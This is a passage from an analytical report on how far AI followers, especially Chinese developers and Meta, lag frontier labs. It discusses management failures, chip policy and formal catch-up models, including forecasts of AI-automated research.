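All these forecasts assume that American developers keep advancing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), who want American companies to slow down together, consider how such a slowdown would affect the gap. They separate what China produces with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and the outputs of American models. A Chinese developer that relies mostly on American sources would have less to copy during a slowdown, while one with enough chips of its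 own could keep advancing.

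## Management and political interference in AI development

Money and chips do not fully determine which AI developers keep up. Meta had far more of both than DeepSeek when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Maverick scored 133.13 on the index, the same as DeepSeek-V3, which had come out 100 days earlier. Hymans attributes similar mismatches between resources and results in nuclear projects to leaders who interfered with their scientists. That idea is hard to test on AI because there are few cases and most inside information comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

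### What went wrong with Llama 4

After releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta trained Behemoth, a very large model whose outputs it used to train the smaller Llama 4 models. In May 2025 Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that engineers had struggled to improve Behemoth substantially and that its launch had slipped to the autumn or later. According to a New York Times report cited by Analytics India Magazine, Meta had finished training the model but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests.

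In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) blame both engineering and leadership. A language model looks back over earlier text as it works, and the compute this takes grows with the square of the text's length. To save compute, Meta divided the text into fixed blocks, so the model processed the first word of each block without access to what came before. This made it harder for the model to follow a chain of reasoning longer than one block. Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem early.

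During the training run, Meta's engineers also changed how the model assigned words to its specialized parts and replaced public web data with text from Meta's own web crawler, which they struggled to clean. Sudden changes of method were also a warning sign in Iraq's nuclear project. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta's teams pursued competing ideas, nobody in charge chose between them, and some ideas went into the model without proper tests.

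Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, complained to the Financial Times that product teams ignored new ideas and chose safe, proven ones, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said the published Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", because the team used different versions of the model for different tests.

Neither account is neutral or complete. LeCun had almost no role in Meta's language models after the first Llama and considers such models a dead end. Patel and colleagues present much of their diagnosis as belief. Both LeCun and Patel's group think Meta chose badly among its researchers' ideas, but they disagree about whether it was too bold or too cautious.

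Meta's delay in adopting reasoning is a simpler explanation for part of the shortfall. When Maverick came out without reasoning, the best public closed model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that scored 145.07, almost 12 points higher. The best closed model without reasoning, GPT-4.5, scored 137.71, so about 7 of the 12 points reflect the delay. That delay may itself be a management failure, but a narrower one than general disorder.

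### How quickly Meta recovered

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. According to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026), Wang's team spent nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods. The result, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. The table uses Epoch's May 2026 scores and measures each model on its release day.

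| Meta's model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag (months) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 129.05 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 133.13 | o1-preview and o1-mini | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155.11 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The two-month estimate of the lag is uncertain. Epoch's September data put Muse Spark 4.6 months behind, and the bottom of its 90 percent interval in May gives the same figure. Meta had therefore closed between about a third and two-thirds of its lag.

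Meta went further in October with Muse Wonder. Lambert (2026) judged in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of it on traditional benchmarks. Meta was competitive again about ten months after the Scale AI deal and close to the top after sixteen. By Hymans's account, China's nuclear program took far longer to recover from the Cultural Revolution.

The speed of the recovery is surprising under Hymans's theory, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, increased his interference. He sidelined the existing generative AI organization, recruited researchers personally and put them under Wang, whom LeCun described as having no research experience. Fortune (2026) reported that the changes left staff feeling whiplashed. In March 2026 Meta set up a separate AI engineering group outside Wang's unit, which many observers saw as a hedge.

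Unlike Yugoslavia, Meta could replace the people it lost. Patel and colleagues estimate that it typically offered its new recruits $200 million over four years, about a hundred times what their peers earned. Many came from OpenAI, Anthropic and other rivals, so they brought knowledge of how successful laboratories worked as well as skill. Bad news also came out faster than in Iraq, because outsiders discovered the problem with the Llama 4 benchmarks almost immediately.

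Better management does not fully explain Meta's progress, because Meta was also adding compute. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger base models, and Meta trained it at a new data center that draws about a gigawatt of power. Muse Spark is better evidence of improved methods. Meta described it as small by design and said its new methods could reach Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the compute. However, the figure is Meta's own, and some of the reduction came from progress across the industry.

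### DeepSeek and the Huawei chips

DeepSeek is a much smaller company, founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also founded a Chinese hedge fund. Liang told the Chinese publication Waves in 2024 that researchers chose their own projects and could use the company's chips without prior approval. He traced one of DeepSeek's best-known efficiency methods to a young researcher's personal interest. This resembles the professional autonomy that Hymans considers essential, although Liang has reason to describe his company flatteringly.

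DeepSeek-R1's success in January 2025 brought political attention. According to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), government officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and the company delayed its next model after failing to train it on them. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

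These articles share one source, so they don't independently confirm the story. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) attributes it to the Financial Times, which relied on three unnamed people. Two months earlier, The Information had given other reasons for the delay. According to TechNode's summary (2025), American export restrictions had made Nvidia's H20 chips scarce, and Liang was dissatisfied with the model's performance.

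Both explanations could be true, since a shortage of Nvidia chips would make Huawei's more attractive. DeepSeek has confirmed only an interest in Chinese hardware. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 the company said the format of its V3.1 model suited domestic chips soon to be released. That statement is not evidence of official pressure or a failed run.

DeepSeek fell further behind that year. The original R1 had trailed by just over a month, but on Epoch's May 2026 data an updated R1 was 5.3 months behind in May 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 was 7.5 months behind in December. Moonshot, which is not part of the Huawei story, was almost as far behind in November. The Huawei attempt may have delayed DeepSeek by some months, but a factor that also affected other Chinese developers, such as chip supply, probably explains more of the lag.

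### Limits on travel and release

Osawa and Liu, in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, reported in early 2025 that company executives had restricted foreign travel for some research staff. Officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, were also screening potential investors before they could meet its leaders. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, it was unclear whether the company or the state was behind the travel limits.

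Later reports make a state role more likely. In May 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* relayed a Bloomberg report that other companies were asking leading researchers to hand over their passports. By late September, Bloomberg's sources said that some executives' spouses and children needed Beijing's permission to go abroad, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

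| Claim | Original report | Unnamed sources | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips | Financial Times, 2025 | Three | Plausible, but one report |
| Failure on those chips delayed a model | Financial Times, 2025 | The same three | The Information gave other reasons |
| DeepSeek restricted staff travel | The Information, 2025 | Three | Likely, since Bloomberg found similar limits elsewhere |
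| Zhejiang officials screened investors | The Information, 2025 | Two others | One report |

None of these reports says that the travel limits delayed a model. The limits could help China keep pace by stopping experienced people from joining American laboratories. Over time, they could also hurt China's progress by cutting researchers off from foreign colleagues and giving ambitious young ones a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict. The physicist Bogdan Povh left Yugoslavia after a similar ban.

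The Chinese government is also taking more control over how companies release their models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, and that online access would fall outside the controls. If registration delays releases, the measured lag of Chinese open-weight models could grow even if their developers work just as fast.

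### State-funded models

Publicly funded programs have produced respectable models but have not stayed near the frontier. BLOOM, an open-weight model, came from a research workshop that began in May 2021 and involved more than a thousand researchers. Two French public agencies gave the project computing time worth an estimated €3 million. The final training run took 117 days on a public supercomputer, and the model came out in July 2022. It was about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then two years old. Researchers at Meta wrote in 2023 that BLOOM could not compete with Google's PaLM-62B or DeepMind's Chinchilla, which each had fewer than half as many parameters.

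Abu Dhabi's government had more success with the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center that it funds. In September 2023 the institute released Falcon 180B, which took about 7 million chip-hours to train, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, reported that it beat GPT-3.5, then about nine months old, on a broad test of knowledge. The institute reached GPT-3.5's level fairly quickly, but its main language models of 2024 and 2025 were much smaller and did not keep up with the frontier.

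These programs provide little evidence about whether state management is slow, because their budgets were small. OpenEuroLLM, a European project that began in February 2025, has €37.4 million for three years, about 0.3 percent of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI. A private company with that budget would probably not match the frontier either.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Nobody has compiled a list of AI projects like Hymans's list of nuclear ones, with start dates, resources and outcomes. The known cases are a biased sample, because journalists look hardest for mismanagement after a model disappoints, and quarrels inside successful laboratories may go unreported. If Muse Spark had failed, the same hiring spree might now be cited as reckless interference.

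A fair test would record each developer's compute, staff turnover and changes of plan before anyone knew how its next model would perform. Until someone collects such data, Meta's case suggests that poor organization can delay a rich company by several months, but it doesn't show how long such delays typically last. In April 2026 Epoch AI called compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and none of these cases disproves that.

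### Would one government project be faster?

Some Americans want the government to take charge of advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with humans at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one legal route, in which the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept its contracts and to take control of enough computing power to prevent rival training runs. Whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

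The best argument that centralizing would speed up development is that it would pool compute. If three equally equipped companies combined theirs, the project would have three times as much as each had. Under the simple formula used earlier for compute deficits, that equals about six months of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a year if it grows threefold. The companies would also stop repeating one another's experiments.

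A merger would also cause delays. Meta took nine months to rebuild its methods within a single company, and a delay that long would erase the whole gain in the faster case. Security clearances could exclude many foreign researchers. The government could also impose other goals on the project, as Chinese officials reportedly did when they encouraged DeepSeek to use domestic chips.

A single national project would also be more vulnerable to its own mistakes. When Behemoth failed, the frontier kept advancing because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working independently. The same error in a national project could stall the whole country's progress. Supporters can answer that a government can fund rival approaches at the same time, as the Manhattan Project did.

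Safety rules would slow a government project further if training had to wait for approval. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize, proposes that technical teams report whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and that a board approve the training of new models. OpenAI's threshold for new safety tests was a doubling of effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would double about every 3.6 months, and a one-month halt at each doubling would take up more than a quarter of the year. However, work could continue during reviews, and private companies could face similar rules.

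Centralizing development could also slow rivals without speeding up the leader. A project under military-style security would probably leak less than companies do, but Soviet spies still stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, which suggests that such security would delay rivals but not stop them.

Pooling resources may benefit a follower more than a leader, because a follower already knows which methods work and so loses less by giving up independent experiments. China could also gain because its scarce chips are spread among Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others. The Soviet bomb project gained from pooling resources, but its physicists kept the freedom to check one another's work. A single Chinese AI project without that freedom could progress more slowly than the companies it replaced.

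## Formal models of leaders and followers

Formal models separate the influences on a follower's lag, such as its chips, its people and what it learns from the leader. Modelers assume how each one affects the follower's speed, then calculate the resulting gap. Few of the inputs are measured, so the models are better at showing which quantities matter than at forecasting.

### The follower equation

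Gan puts capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers. At 1, it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. The follower's progress per month is:

a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B) / φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The term before the plus sign is the speed of the follower's own research, which starts at a for a follower at level 0. The factor e^(γt) is the growth of its research capacity over t months. The ratio φ(F_B) / φ(0) is the speedup from the follower's own AI, which makes research ten times as fast at level 1 as at level 0.

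The term after the plus sign is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's, so F − F_B is the gap, and diffusion closes a share δ of it every month. If the follower moves ahead, diffusion stops.

Gan chose a and δ to fit a scenario with a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, both judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development. On these assumptions, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The follower starts 0.058 below level 0, so in the first month diffusion adds about 0.0062 and its own research adds about 0.0014. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

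That share depends heavily on the assumed lag. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, Gan found that a twelve-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 percent if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

The calibration also makes the follower's own research very weak. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, which makes the follower's own research equivalent to what it could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. The best-funded Chinese companies probably have several times that share. In Gan's versions with stronger followers, one whose own research is equivalent to about 7 percent of the leader's compute catches a halted leader in 9.1 months, and one at about 18 percent does so in 7.6 months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore need eight or nine months instead of twelve.

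### A worked example

A simplified version with constant speeds shows why a follower can stay the same distance behind for years. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not Gan's. Suppose the leader gains g points a month, the follower's own research adds h points, and diffusion closes a share d of the gap. Each month the gap changes by:

g − h − d × gap

The gap stops changing when it equals (g − h) / d. Dividing this gap by the leader's speed, g, gives a lag of (1 − h/g) / d months.

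If the leader gains 1.2 points a month (g), and the follower gains 0.4 points from its own research (h) plus a tenth of the gap through diffusion (d = 0.1), the gap settles at 8 points, a lag of 6.7 months. The follower then gains 0.4 points a month from research and 0.8 from diffusion, which matches the leader. At a gap of 12 points, the follower would gain 1.6 points a month and narrow the gap, while at 4 points it would gain only 0.8 and fall further behind.

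| Case | g | h | d | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Both speeds double | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 16 | 6.7 |
| Diffusion halves | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 16 | 13.3 |
| Only the leader's speed doubles | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 20 | 8.3 |
| Only the follower's research doubles | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Follower's research doubles, diffusion halves | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 8 | 6.7 |

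Doubling both speeds doubles the gap but leaves the lag unchanged, because the leader also covers the wider gap twice as fast. Halving diffusion eventually doubles the lag, but the gap takes about fourteen months to get halfway from 8 points to 16. If real laboratories behave like this, the full effect of the 2026 crackdown on distillation would not be visible before 2028.

The followers in the first and last rows have the same gap and lag, although the last one does twice as much of its own research and copies half as efficiently. Even perfectly accurate benchmark scores therefore cannot show how much a follower depends on copying.

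If the leader stopped, a follower would catch up in ln(1 + d × gap / h) / d months, which is 11 months for the first follower and about 8 for the second. A government planning a pause would need to know which kind of rival it faced.

If the leader only slows down, the follower also slows because it has less to copy. In the example, halving the leader's speed to 0.6 points a month eventually halves the follower's speed too, but the lead still shrinks to 2 points, or 3.3 months.

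Growing compute also shortens the time a follower needs to catch up during a pause. Gan considers an agreement under which both sides stop improving their models but keep adding chips. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed development would need twelve months to catch up. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the capability gap had not changed.

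### Do developers gain most where they trail?

In Gan's equation, a follower gains more from the leader the further behind it is. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked for a similar pattern in ratings from LM Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. They compared how far a developer trailed its best rival in a category, such as coding or creative writing, with how much its next release improved in that category. The analysis covered the twelve developers with enough releases.

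Raman and colleagues found that when a developer was 10 points further behind in a category, its next release typically improved by 4.8 points more there. They checked for measurement noise and concluded that it did not explain the pattern alone, though part of the pattern could be luck, because a model that scores unusually badly once will tend to score better next time. They also found that the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026, and that the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

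These findings fit Gan's equation but do not show that the improvement came from copying. Raman and colleagues explain the improvement by diminishing returns. A developer that has neglected mathematics still has easy improvements to make there, while the leader has already made them. A developer working in isolation could show the same pattern. Raman and colleagues make no claim about causes.

### Whether cheaper models keep pace depends on the measure

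In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a July 2026 paper, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study whether developers with small, fixed budgets can keep up with companies that spend more every year. Even a fixed budget buys more effective compute over time, because hardware and training methods improve for everyone. The researchers prove that the two kinds of developer eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a success rate.

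On a measure without an upper limit, the gap between the leader and the follower closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. The capability scale behind indexes like Epoch's rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a gap on that scale would keep growing.

An invented example shows how one trend can give both results. Two developers start by failing 40 percent of a fixed set of tasks, and every tenfold increase in effective compute halves the failure rate. The rich developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the other's grows threefold. The last column uses the approximation that the length of task a model can finish is inversely proportional to its error rate.

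| Year | Rich developer's success | Fixed-budget developer's success | Difference (points) | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 90.0% | 79.4% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 89.3% | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 97.2% | 2.7 | 18 |

The difference in success rates rises and then almost disappears, while the rich developer's advantage in task length keeps growing. The time lag also grows. The other developer reaches the rich developer's year 2 level in year 4.2 and the year 4 level in year 8.4.

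A follower can look nearly level on a test while falling years further behind. Fogelson and colleagues compare this to chess, where a cheap smartphone now beats any human, so a stronger engine makes little difference to someone who only wants to beat people. They conclude that compute controls delay a rival but do not stop it when a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability. If the advantage comes only from having the best model, the controls can preserve a lasting gap.

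The proof assumes that improvements in hardware and methods reach everyone. If leading companies kept their best methods secret, cheaper models would still converge as long as some shared progress continued, but more slowly. The assumption of a fixed budget is too pessimistic for companies like Tencent, whose spending is rising fast.

### When a lead never closes

In the models described so far, copying usually limits how far behind a follower falls. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when a lead would instead keep widening. The model has two rival blocs that both use AI that can replace human workers. It tracks gaps in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it and in their hardware, and calculates the resulting gap in income.

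Imitation and catch-up normally shrink the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware between leader and follower. The rates λx, λz and λh describe how each of these gaps would change without the influence of the others, and a negative rate means that the gap shrinks. The gaps can also widen one another. Wider deployment improves the technology at rate β, better technology widens deployment at rate ρ, and higher income pays for more hardware at rate μ.

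| Route | How the lead feeds itself | Condition | Extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up AI research | λx > 0 | 1,942 |
| Hardware moat | Income buys chips, which allow wider use and better AI | β × μ > λx × (λh + μ) | 80 |
| Development flywheel | Use produces data that improve the AI, which widens use | β × ρ > λx × λz | 2 |

A lead can widen even when each advantage would fade by itself. For example, the technology and deployment gaps might each fade by 20 percent a year, while each also adds 30 percent of its own size to the other. Both gaps then grow by about 10 percent a year, because β × ρ (0.09) exceeds λx × λz (0.04). If each added only 10 percent, both would shrink.

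Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with randomly chosen values. The leader earned at least 100 times as much as the follower within twenty years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. The last column of the table counts these outcomes by route.

These percentages are not probabilities that such a lead will happen. Sytsma drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so more than 60 percent of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion, which largely explains why 96 percent of the extreme outcomes involved one. The model also assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labor and that humans do not lose control of it. It measures income, which need not follow test scores. Sytsma acknowledges that if imitation became stronger as the gap widened, a runaway lead would level off at a very large but finite size.

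A shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years for an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years for the other routes. It also tests a response in which the follower slows the leader's research and limits its hardware once the leader's income is five times its own. This prevented the 100-fold gap in over 90 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one.

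The leader keeps its hardware advantage only if it continues to earn more than its rivals. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and Xu studied revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. They found that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks, and that newer models from rival companies take four-fifths of the lost share. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so the model's revenue barely fell. But buyers on OpenRouter can switch easily, and a leader that stopped releasing better models would soon lose them.

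### What happens when AI does AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish several measures of how much research their models do. In the table, the share of code comes from an Anthropic securities filing, reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), and the share of research work comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the test of research judgment. The OpenAI figures come from Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

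| Company | Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of code written by Claude | – | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude's success at choosing the next research step, compared with a human researcher | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
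| OpenAI | Agents' research output per human workday | – | Over 3 workdays (September 2026) |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four human hours that agents complete unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |

All of these measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI's figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Anthropic's code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

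Automation seems to have had a modest effect on the lag so far. In the worked example, doubling only the leader's speed lengthens the lag from 6.7 to 8.3 months. Since followers also use AI in their research, the actual effect is probably smaller.

The argument that leads will compound in the future is that a leader with a better model will do research faster and so build a still better model, while the follower works with a weaker one. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and only compute limits the pace. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

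Suppose the leader in the worked example became ten times as fast, gaining 12 points a month, while the follower's own research still added 0.4. The gap would settle at 116 points, about eight years of progress at the leader's original speed. But the lag would be only 9.7 months, because in this model the lag can't exceed 1/d, or ten months, however fast the leader moves.

That limit probably would not hold. The follower would have to gain nearly 12 points a month, almost all of it by copying, and a developer short of chips could hardly train new models that quickly. Diffusion would probably fall, and the lag would then grow. The formula makes copying more productive as the gap widens, but it does not account for whether the follower has the compute to use what it learns.

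Sytsma's highest value for λx is based on the assumptions that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the quality of AI, and that only a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lasting advantage after rivals imitate the leader. The technology gap would then double about every seventeen months, but it would not grow at all if rivals could copy everything.

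Diminishing returns could also stop a lead from compounding. Each improvement in AI speeds up research, but the next improvement may be harder to find. A lead grows by itself only if the gain in speed outweighs the extra difficulty. Gan assumes that returns to compute diminish so strongly that ten times the compute makes research only about three times as fast. Nobody has yet reliably measured either effect for research done mostly by AI.

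A shortage of compute could slow an intelligence explosion because automated researchers still need chips to run their experiments. The shortage would limit the leader's speed but might not help the follower. If good ideas become plentiful while chips remain scarce, the company with more chips can test more of the ideas. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, and automation could make it even more important.

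Followers can also use AI to copy faster. An automated engineer could reproduce a published method in days, and a follower that can buy access to the leader's best model gets much of the same research help as the leader. A leader can withhold that help by keeping its strongest models for internal use, so how much a lead compounds depends partly on how long companies wait before releasing their models.

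The AI Futures Project proposes reversing that advantage by letting companies use a model for AI research only if they had trained it at least nine months earlier. The public would then get new models before the companies' own researchers did. Gan simulated a rule of this kind for a leader whose rival does not slow down. The leader stayed ahead, but when its lead was smallest, it could have halted for only 3.9 months before the follower caught up, compared with 9.9 months without the rule.
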